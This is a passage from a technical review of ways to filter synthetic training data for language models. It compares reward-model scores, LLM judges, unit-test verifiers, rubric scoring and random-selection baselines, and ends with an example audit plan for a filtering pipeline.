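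The formula also has a problem with pairwise reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. If the average reward is −6, a loss of 0.6 gives a score of −2.14 and a loss of 0.8 gives −1.76, so the less compatible responses rank higher. The developer would first have to shift the rewards above zero, and the size of the shift could change the ranking.

The evidence for compatibility itself is better. Gemma 2 2B did best when trained on responses from its own instruction-tuned version, averaging 12.9, compared with 11.7 for responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-3B also did best with its own instruction-tuned version. These results show that a small, closely related generator can be more useful than a much stronger one, although the method isn't practical because anyone who has the tuned version doesn't need to train another. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those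 That Fit* (2025) uses the same idea to select data, keeping the response to each instruction that is most probable under the base model.

### Choosing among one generator's responses

A score that ranks generators well may still be a poor way to choose among one generator's responses. To test this, Xu and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 write five responses to each instruction and scored them with ArmoRM. The table shows the average benchmark result after training on different choices of response.

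| Response to each instruction | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ArmoRM score of five | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| One ordinary random sample | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Most probable token at each step | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Lowest ArmoRM score of five | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Training on the highest-scoring responses improved the results by only 0.2 and 0.7 points over ordinary sampling, and it required five times as much generation. Training on the lowest-scoring responses reduced the results by 1.7 and 1.6 points. If responses became steadily more useful for training as their scores rose, the gain and the loss would be about equal. ArmoRM therefore seems better at identifying responses that make poor training data than at finding the most useful ones. That would make it suitable for a mild threshold like Magpie's, which mainly removes bad responses.

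The choice of generator mattered far more. Switching the generator from the largest Llama 3.1 to the largest Qwen2.5 raised Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B's average from 7.7 to 15.0.

### Maths solutions with high scores and low utility

The generators in that study wrote entirely different responses, so it is hard to tell why one set was more useful than another. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared different solutions to the same maths problems. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model attempt 100,000 problems eight times each, and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. GPT-5.2 then removed stray text from these solutions without changing the reasoning.

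The researchers then made three other sets of solutions to the same problems. The first contained the source dataset's own solutions. For the second, GPT-5.2 repaired the small model's solutions, having been told to change as little as possible. For the third, GPT-5.2 solved the problems from scratch. A 72-billion-parameter reward model for maths scored all four sets, and the researchers trained a copy of the small model on each. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

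| Solutions | Mean reward | Perplexity | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's own | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| From the source dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| Small model's, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.1 | 22.7 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the small model predicts the text before training. A value of 2 means that its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Under dynamic fine-tuning, accuracy fell from one set to the next as reward and perplexity rose.

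Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps a hundredth of its influence. This stabilises training, but the model learns little from text to which it assigns low probability. The method may therefore favour the model's own solutions, regardless of their quality.

Under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the reversal disappeared. The top-scoring set did slightly better than the lowest-scoring one, at 23.3% against 22.7%, and both did better than the two sets in between. Ordinary fine-tuning gave mixed results on the three other models Qian and colleagues tested.

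| Model in training | Dynamic: GPT-5.2's solutions (%) | Dynamic: own solutions (%) | Ordinary: GPT-5.2's solutions (%) | Ordinary: own solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.0 | 37.1 | 23.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 45.0 | 29.2 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

Training each model on its own solutions gave the best results in every comparison under dynamic fine-tuning, but in only two of four under ordinary fine-tuning. Dynamic fine-tuning also gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning for every set, so a developer would have good reason to use it, which makes the advantage of a model's own solutions relevant in practice.

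The small differences are uncertain. Qian and colleagues say they averaged 16 attempts per problem, but for the two Qwen models, every result on the 30-problem and 40-problem tests corresponds to a whole number of problems solved. Averages over 16 attempts would rarely do that. If these results come from single attempts, solving one more problem raises the overall average by at least half a point. The gap between 30.0% and 37.1% is much larger than that. The gap between the model's own solutions and the repaired ones is less certain, because it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 on one test at a lower learning rate.

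### Repairing solutions without changing their style

Qian and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2's repairs fixed the logic, which should help training, and also replaced the small model's loose style with a compact one. In one problem about two people's ages, the small model tried the ages 13, 14, 15 and 16 in turn, and GPT-5.2 replaced these trials with a single line about divisibility by 5. The small model's version also contained a wrong equation. Checking the final answer hadn't caught it because the equation happened to give the right answer, 25, at the wrong age.

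To separate the two effects, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and, separately, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for repairs that kept the small model's style, including its spacing and its trial and error. They trained with dynamic fine-tuning.

| Repaired solutions | Mean reward | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ordinary repair | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2, style kept | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.2 |
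| Qwen, style kept | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.1 |

The two GPT-5.2 versions make the best comparison because they differ only in the repair instructions the model was given. Keeping the style raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Both style-preserving versions also did better than the unrepaired solutions, which scored 37.1%, so repairing the logic probably helped too.

The reward scores were a poor guide to the data's usefulness here, but these results don't support a general rule that higher-scoring data is worse. The style-preserving set from GPT-5.2 had the second-highest reward and the second-highest accuracy of the six. Across all six sets, the rank correlation between reward and accuracy is −0.66 for the main reward model. For two other reward models that scored the same solutions, it works out at −0.26 (a Skywork model) and 0.20 (a Nemotron model). With only six sets, none of these correlations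 is clearly different from zero. All three reward models ranked the small model's own solutions last or second to last, although those solutions were more useful than three of the other sets.

Some earlier studies found that stronger models produce better training data. OpenMathInstruct-2, a 2024 paper presenting a maths dataset, reported that a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters did better when trained on a strong model's solutions than on an equal number from a weak one. Qian and colleagues point out that this project put all solutions into one concise format and rewrote dense arithmetic by rule, which would have reduced differences in style. In 2025, Bansal and colleagues found that weaker generators produced better training data when both had the same computing budget, but that stronger ones won some comparisons with equal numbers of solutions. Qian and colleagues suggest that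 where the stronger generators won, their style suited the model being trained.

Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them directly. One obvious test would be to rewrite GPT-5.2's solutions in the OpenMathInstruct-2 format and train on them again. Unless compatibility is measured before training, the compatibility explanation could fit almost any result.

### How much of the data is response

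In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) tested four simple measures that don't require a reward model: the total length of an example, the ratio of response length to prompt length, the rarity of the words in the response, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. For each of two datasets, they sorted the examples by each measure, split them into three groups with about the same number of tokens, and trained two base models on each group.

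The length ratio predicted training utility best. Training on examples with a high ratio led to lower perplexity on held-out data, and this hardly changed when the researchers first removed the examples whose prompts and responses were most similar. Similarity also seemed useful, partly because it overlapped with the length ratio. On one dataset, the examples with middling similarity did best, but they lost their advantage once the researchers removed the examples with high length ratios.

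The explanation may simply be the length of the responses relative to the prompts. In one dataset, the group with the highest ratios had a median prompt of 44 tokens and a median response of 24.5. The other two groups had a median prompt of 113.5 tokens and a median response of 3. Responses therefore make up roughly 36% of a typical example in the first group and 3% in the others. Since the response provides most of the training signal, a model trained on the first group gets far more to learn from in the same number of tokens, even if the individual responses are no better.

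The study used one random seed and no reward model, and the LLM judge's scores overlapped heavily between groups. But it suggests that comparing any reward filter with one that uses only length would be a useful control. Many reward models favour long responses, so their scores may predict how useful data is for training partly because long responses contain more to learn from.

### Random selection as a baseline

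A filter also has to beat a random sample of the same size, which takes almost no effort to draw. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, found that this is surprisingly hard. They used two large pools, the million examples in OpenHermes 2.5 and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. From each pool, they selected 10,000 examples with each of six published methods and drew five random samples of the same size. The table shows average results on tests of reasoning, maths, code, knowledge and instruction following, all of which a program can score.

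| Pool and base model | Five random samples (%) | Six selection methods (%) | Longest examples (%) | All data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 47.6 to 53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 54.0 to 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 51.2 to 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 to 60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

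Most methods scored within or below the range of the random samples. Xia and colleagues think variety is the reason, because a random sample keeps the mix of the original pool. Their evidence is that some methods improved when they had to choose from every topic cluster. On OpenHermes, a method that picks the text the model predicts least accurately gained 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. Other methods changed little, and in two cases the result fell.

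None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection, but the significance test was weak. It pooled scores from different benchmarks, which can range from 33% to 83% for a single model, so it would hardly detect a consistent one-point improvement. With Qwen2 on WildChat, three of the six methods did better than all five random samples, though by less than a point.

Xia and colleagues tested only methods in which a model scores data without help from a stronger one, for example by using its own loss or uncertainty. They left out external scorers as too expensive for pools of this size. That is reasonable for GPT-4, but a reward model can score a million responses in a few hours. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about data selection in general, but they did not test reward models.

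*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar surprise. The researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples by how well structured they were and trained a model on the top 15,607. The model reached 69.5, the same as with all the data, while a random sample of the same size gave 69.0. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points.

### Replies to the random baseline

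Other studies show that selection can beat random sampling, though this depends partly on the size of the pool. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) used Stanford's Alpaca dataset, which has only 52,000 examples. Random samples of 1% to 15% always produced worse models than the full dataset, while the paper's own selection method produced better ones. Alpaca is an early synthetic dataset with many flawed examples, so there was probably more to gain from filtering it.

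Selection also works in large pools if the method is good enough. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random selection was again a strong baseline, beating all but two of the methods tested. But RDS+, which selects examples that a language model represents similarly to samples of the target tasks, beat a balanced random selection at every size. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it nearly matched training on the whole pool (50.8 against 50.9), and with more than a million it did better. When the computation needed for selection is included, RDS+ beat random selection for the same total computation only from about 326,000 selected examples, whereas Xia and colleagues selected at most 50,000.

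Knowing the target data also helps when selecting training data. *Train on Validation (ToV)* reports lower test loss with its selection method than with random selection. It found a small gain even when the training pool and the target data came from the same source, where a random sample should already be a good match. However, lower loss means only that the model predicts the test responses better, which may not make it more useful.

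These replies weaken the claim that random selection is almost always enough, but they don't show that reward scores are a good way to select data, because none of these methods uses one. The closest test is Xu and colleagues' comparison with ordinary sampling, where the responses ArmoRM scored highest were 0.2 to 0.7 points better.

### When better selection makes no measurable difference

*Poolwise* tests more directly whether better-selected data trains a better model. Responses selected by raw reward score had received higher human ratings than responses selected by score minus the prompt's average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore filtered a pool both ways, kept 30% each time, and used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The two selections shared a little under half of their data.

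LLM judges showed no clear preference between the models trained on the two selections. One model won 51% of comparisons against the other, with an interval of 49% to 54% for one judge and 49% to 52% for a second.

The experiment probably couldn't have detected a difference between the two selections, so this result doesn't show that they were equally useful. The trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the original model, so the training had no measurable effect. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge gave a consistent verdict on 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call the comparison preliminary and don't claim a benefit for the trained model.

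### When the judge shares the filter's tastes

A reliable judge can still mislead if it overrates the same things as the reward model that filtered the data. Suppose both overrate confident responses. The reward model keeps confident responses, the model trained on them learns to sound confident, and the judge scores it higher for that confidence. In the earlier bell-curve example, the average score of the top tenth was twice its average quality. A judge with the same errors as the reward model would give that tenth the same inflated average.

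This risk applies to much of the evidence for reward filters. ArmoRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, and GPT models judge the responses in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. RIP's gains on chat tasks and the small gains from best-of-5 selection both come from selecting data with ArmoRM and measuring the results on these benchmarks.

Li, Sun and colleagues measured a closely related problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025), in which a judge favours models trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each responded to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of responses, then used the three generators as judges to compare the trained models.

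The leakage score compares win rates under two judges. Suppose the model trained on GPT-4o's text wins 62% of its comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 38% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that. The leakage score averages this excess with the corresponding excess for the model trained on Gemini's text when Gemini is the judge.

| Pair of generators and judges | Leakage with Mistral 7B (%) | Leakage with Qwen2.5 14B (%) |
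|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The measured bias is large in the pairs that include Gemini and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. A low score doesn't prove that two judges are unbiased, because the measure only detects differences between them. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate the same style, that bias cancels out. Adding a second judge with similar preferences would therefore not solve the problem.

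The bias can occur even when the generator and judge are different models. For the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score was still 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two other models from the same series, were the judges. It was 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are from the same companies but different series. The bias also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the related generator, and no share was small enough to be safe.

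Style seems to be a large part of the cause. In a separate test with this pair, another model rewrote the responses to remove their characteristic style, and the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't identify which responses came from models trained on their own text, but a small classifier identified the source 82% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source.

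A reward filter usually chooses between responses without writing them, which seems to carry over less of the judge's preferences than writing them would. In one version of the experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini only to choose the better of two responses, then trained on these choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the generators' own text. This is the closest of their experiments to reward filtering, and it suggests that circular evaluation can inflate a filter's gains but may not account for large ones. However, the result comes from one pair of judges and only two responses per prompt, and selecting the best of 64 would favour the filter's preferences more strongly.

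### Judges and definite answers can disagree

Tests with definite answers avoid most of this circularity. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on maths questions and more on writing and programming. The best evidence that a reward filter helps on such tests comes from *CoT-Self-Instruct*. In that paper, filtering with RIP improved accuracy in maths and science, a gain that a GPT judge's preferences can't explain.

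Which selection method looks better can also depend on whether the trained model is scored by a judge or tested on questions with definite answers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares a method based on instruction-following difficulty with DEITA, which combines difficulty with quality. The first did better on the judge-scored AlpacaEval 2, and DEITA did better on a set of hard reasoning questions. A developer who looked at only one benchmark could therefore pick the wrong method for the other kind of task.

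Length shows why both kinds of test are useful. In the study of response generators, GPT-4 did worse than all six open models in a separate comparison, averaging 5.7 against 16.2 for the best of them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges marked it down because its responses were shorter. If so, their measure of training utility partly reflected the judges' preference for longer responses. But training on long examples can also have real benefits. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the longest examples from each topic cluster, it did better on tests scored by a program than with any random sample, by 2.2 points using OpenHermes data and 1.2 using WildChat. Qwen2 showed no such gain.

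## What other checks can replace or support a reward model?

Verifiers, LLM judges, reasoning reward models and human reviewers can all find faults that a single score doesn't reveal, but none can fully replace a reward model. In the few experiments that filter the same pool in several ways, the choice of problems often matters more than the check applied to the answers.

| Check | What it detects best | Cost | Common failures |
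|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Wrong final answers, broken code, violated format rules | Cheap to run, but needs tests or known answers | Wrong or incomplete tests, loss of hard problems |
| LLM judge with written criteria | Whatever the criteria describe, such as unsupported claims | One written verdict per response | Plausible errors, bias towards familiar styles |
| Reasoning reward model | Subtle differences between two responses | Tens to hundreds of times slower than a scalar model | Good verdicts for bad reasons |
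| Human review of a sample | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Often a dollar or more per label | Disagreement, tiny coverage |

### Unit tests and answer matching

A verifier for synthetic code usually runs tests that a language model also wrote, and these tests can be poor. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) examined 300 Python solutions, of which 200 had passed a simple set of model-written tests and 100 had failed. Programmers judged only 21% of the tests to be both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07).

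To see how such tests affect training, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on 70,000 solutions from each filter, plus a fixed set of other data. They repeated the training three times per filter and measured how many programming problems the model solved on the first attempt. Tests that targeted edge cases raised the score by 3 points over tests based on the problem description alone. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one also added 3 points, but requiring three or four made the results worse.

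The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. In a separate experiment with a looser pass mark, a dataset with 40% hard problems gave results 6 points better than one with 20%. Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests usually worked better than accepting only those that passed every test, but the benefit depended on good tests. On one difficult benchmark, a looser pass mark raised the score by a point with the edge-case tests and lowered it by half a point with the simple ones.

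Correctness still mattered. For 41,000 samples, the researchers compared training on solutions that mostly passed their tests with training on mostly failing solutions to the same problems. The passing solutions gave results 3 points better. Because the problems were identical, this is fairly direct evidence that correct solutions are more useful for training.

A model can also write a program that checks answers instead of writing the answers. For example, it is easier to check that a timetable has no clashes than to construct one. In *ReSyn* (2026), accuracy during reinforcement learning rose fastest when the model had written checkers, followed by code that computed a reference answer, then answers it had written directly. Matching a response against a machine-made answer can give the wrong score if that answer is wrong.

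### LLM judges with written criteria

*FineInstructions* shows that a small judge can filter data at a large scale. Its judge has 3.8 billion parameters and rates each pair of instruction and answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer is irrelevant and 5 means it addresses the request without vague, repetitive or unnecessary text. The pipeline keeps pairs that score at least 4, leaving a dataset of more than a billion pairs.

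To test the filter, the researchers trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. On a 300-billion-token corpus, the model trained on filtered data won 61.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the other. On a 23-billion-token corpus, it won 46.5%. Filtering lowered accuracy on MixEval, a benchmark of questions with reference answers, by 0.3 points on the larger corpus and raised it by 1.6 points on the smaller one. The researchers conclude that filtering helps overall, but the evidence is mixed, and the experiment did not compare the filter with a reward model.

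A judge can also apply different tests to the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this in CuratorKIT, an open-source library for building training datasets. Its judge scores each response from 0 to 1 on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, and averages the scores. The chosen response must average above a threshold and the rejected one below it. This removes pairs whose chosen response is poor, whereas pairing the best response with the worst would keep them.

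The rule doesn't guarantee a clear contrast, though. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps a pair that scores 0.71 and 0.69 but drops one that scores 0.95 and 0.72. A developer who wants a clear contrast should also require a minimum gap between the two scores.

CuratorKIT has a second check for answers based on a source document. A judge reads the exact passage the generator worked from and looks for unsupported claims. A response must pass both this check and the quality check, whereas Meta's filter for Llama 3 accepted an example if either of two measures was high. Among samples from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, 18.4% failed both checks, 32.3% failed only the quality check and 7.3% failed only the source check. The quality check therefore caught 72% of the samples that failed the source check. The source check catches some samples that the quality check misses, but fewer than the researchers'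 description of largely separate failures suggests.

The training gains were small. Filtering with both checks raised word overlap with the reference answers from 0.523 to 0.539 for the smallest generator, and by 0.003 for the two larger ones. CuratorKIT also records why each sample failed and applies a matching repair, such as regenerating the answer with stricter instructions to use the source. These repairs recovered 32.5% of rejected samples, compared with 24.9% for trying again without them.

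Some developers check a judge by comparing it with another judge. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which builds training data for AI agents, a judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 agent runs. A second model agreed with its overall decision on 91 of 100 sampled runs. If both kept about 65% of runs, they would agree on about 55% by chance, so the kappa would be about 0.8, which is good agreement. But agreement doesn't show how often the decisions were right, because two judges can make the same mistake.

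### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train a model that answers questions about images. Several language models propose criteria for each question, and a later step merges them into one list. Each criterion has a weight and is either essential or additional.

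The system checks criteria in two ways. If a program can check the criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and the program compares it with the target. The language model doesn't receive the target, so it can't copy it. For other criteria, an LLM judge compares the response with a reference text and scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model receives the image, because a model that did might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

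Suppose a question asks for the time on a station clock and a description of the platform. The time is an essential criterion with a weight of 0.6, and two details of the description are additional criteria with weights of 0.2 each. A weighted sum would give 0.4 to a response with the wrong time and a perfect description. This system gives it zero, because failing an essential criterion cancels the other points. In the Nemotron formula, a high complexity score could make up for factual errors.

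Yu and colleagues tested the scoring on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, 250 of each of four types. The table shows how often the bad responses received undeserved credit.

| | Full system (%) | Without the checking program (%) | With the target visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
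| Written to fool the scorer | 18.0 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Accuracy on ordinary responses | 95.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was nearly the same in all three versions, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have shown which was easiest to fool. The reference labels came from votes among several language models, so the 95% measures agreement with those models. Even the full system gave undeserved credit fairly often when a response reasoned towards an answer but never stated one.

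In reinforcement learning, rubric scoring outperformed checking only the final answer by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. The paper doesn't test rubrics as a filter for a fixed dataset, but a developer could test such a filter on the same kinds of bad response.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

*Think Twice* describes a reward model that compares two responses to an instruction by writing an analysis in two stages. In the first stage, it selects a few of nine possible criteria and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses in light of those problems and names the better one.

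Suppose both responses solve a maths problem and one contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. In the first stage, the model might select logical reasoning and computational precision, and flag the multiplication as doubtful. In the second, it would redo the multiplication, get 56 and choose the other response. A scalar model has to reflect the error in one number without writing out any steps.

The reward model learned this procedure through reinforcement learning on preference pairs. Its reward was 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for output in the wrong format. Removing the second stage lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points on one benchmark, but adding a third or fourth also made results worse. The training didn't reward the quality of the analysis. Chen and colleagues found with another generative reward model that training on verdicts alone can make judgements on individual criteria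 less accurate.

The table compares the two versions of this model with the best scalar model in the paper. RMB is another benchmark of preference judgements. The last row assumes that the hardware, two H100 processors, handles one item at a time.

| | Scalar, 70 billion parameters | Reasoning, 8 billion | Reasoning, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (%) | 95.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| RM-Bench (%) | 70.9 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
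| RMB (%) | 70.5 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| Average (%) | 78.8 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Seconds per item | 0.25 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| Time for 100,000 items | 7 hours | 11 days | 18 days |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from RM-Bench, where a wrong response may look better than the right one. But better training data can have a similar effect. The scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, although its developers may have relied too heavily on public benchmarks. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their base networks and training data.

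This model compares two responses at a time, so a developer can't apply a score threshold to single responses. Choosing the best of five takes four comparisons in a knockout, or ten if the model compares every pair. The extra computation is easier to justify if a scalar model first removes the obviously bad responses and the slower model compares only the close candidates.

### Filtering the same pool in different ways

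The ideal experiment would filter the same pool separately with a reward model, a judge, a verifier and random selection, keep the same number of examples each time, and train a model on each set. Each available experiment covers part of this design.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared filters for reasoning data. A strong model wrote 63,200 answers to maths problems, and each filter kept 31,600 of them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each filtered set and tested it on eight benchmarks in maths, code and science.

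| Filter | Answers kept | Maths accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random choice | 31,600 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 31,600 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Remove non-English answers | 31,600 | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Keep answers that a GPT model verified | 31,600 | 61.4 | 40.0 |

No filter did better than random choice on maths, and verification by a GPT model did 3.4 points worse than random choice, more than twice the standard error of the difference. The paper doesn't establish why, but the filter may have removed answers to the hardest problems, as the strict unit tests did. For code and science, some filters did better than others, but none improved on the full set enough to justify discarding half the answers. The researchers therefore left answer filtering out of their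 final pipeline.

Choosing which questions to answer helped much more. Compared with choosing at random, the best filters improved average results by about 4% for maths and 6% for code. The best filter for code kept the questions that a language model rated most difficult, while the best one for maths kept the questions that a language model answered at greatest length.

For programming data, Gureja and colleagues compared model-written tests with two LLM judges, each of which chose one solution it considered correct. Training on the judges' choices worked about as well as training on solutions that passed the edge-case tests, and better than training on those that passed the simple tests. The judges' selections overlapped with those of the edge-case tests by only about a third, so quite different sets of solutions can be about equally useful.

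The closest comparison between a reward model and a verifier is in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, described earlier. The reward-based RIP filter did better than no filter, and answer consistency did best. Both methods select questions, which fits the pattern in *OpenThoughts*.

A verifier alone doesn't determine the outcome, either. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) used the same verifier with several ways of generating data. Some of the models did worse than those trained on human data. The paper's own method, which changes how instructions are generated and selected, did better.

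### An audit before filtering 100,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 25,000 synthetic instructions with four responses each, and plans to keep the 30,000 responses with the highest reward scores. An audit can test this plan at moderate cost. The results below are invented, and their margins are 95% intervals.

The first step is to choose 200 instructions at random and have people rate all 800 responses to them without seeing the reward model's scores. Two reviewers should rate each response, since their agreement limits how well any score can match their ratings. They should rate correctness separately from overall quality, because people can like a false response. If 60% of the responses are good, the margin of error on that share is about 4.5 percentage points. It would be 3.4 points if the responses were unrelated, but responses to the same instruction tend to resemble each other. The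 developer needs to estimate the share of good responses in the pool because the share after filtering depends heavily on it.

The second step compares the scores with the labels in two ways. To test ranking within prompts, the developer takes one pair of differently rated responses from each instruction that has one. If there are 150 such pairs and the reward model ranks 70% of them correctly, the interval runs from 63% to 77%. To test ranking between prompts, the developer pools all 800 responses and checks how many of the 240 with the highest scores are good. If 75% are, the margin is about 7 points, so an improvement over the original 60% is fairly clear. *Poolwise* showed that a reward model can do well on one test and poorly on the other. If only the ranking within prompts is good, the developer should keep the best response to each instruction rather than the highest-scoring responses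 overall. Sorting the same 800 responses by length is a useful control, because length alone matched users' votes almost as often as ArmoRM did.

Next, the developer compares the length and topics of the data before and after filtering. A program can measure the length of every response, so there is no sampling error. A language model can label the topics of 2,000 random responses from each set. A topic with a 5% share then has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to detect a fall to 1.7%, as in the earlier tax law example. This check matters because even a small length bonus changes a dataset's style with little effect on average quality, and a single threshold can shift the mix of topics.

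Reading the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring responses can reveal faults that a random sample misses. If one response in 1,000 has a hugely inflated score, a pool of 100,000 contains about 100 of them, and they will be at the top. A random sample of 800 has a 45% chance of containing none. Among the lowest scores, the developer should look for correct answers to hard problems, answers that are short because the user asked for brevity, and honest expressions of doubt. To estimate how common a fault is, the developer needs a random sample of the kept responses, because the extremes aren't representative. If reviewers find no serious fault in 300 randomly sampled responses, the true rate is probably below 1%.

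The last step is to train separate small models on the 30,000 filtered responses, 30,000 random ones and the 30,000 longest. Each set needs at least three training runs, because results vary from run to run. The tests should include questions with definite answers, since an LLM judge may have the same biases as the reward model. If exactly one of two models is correct on 20% of the questions, the margin of error on their difference in accuracy is 2.8 points with 1,000 questions and 1.2 points with 5,000.

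Even the larger test would probably miss a gain as small as the 0.2 to 0.7 points that Xu and colleagues found when they trained on the best of five responses. It can still detect a filter that does serious harm, such as the GPT verification in *OpenThoughts*. If the filtered set does no better than the random one, the developer should also train on all 100,000 responses, because the filter may be discarding useful data.
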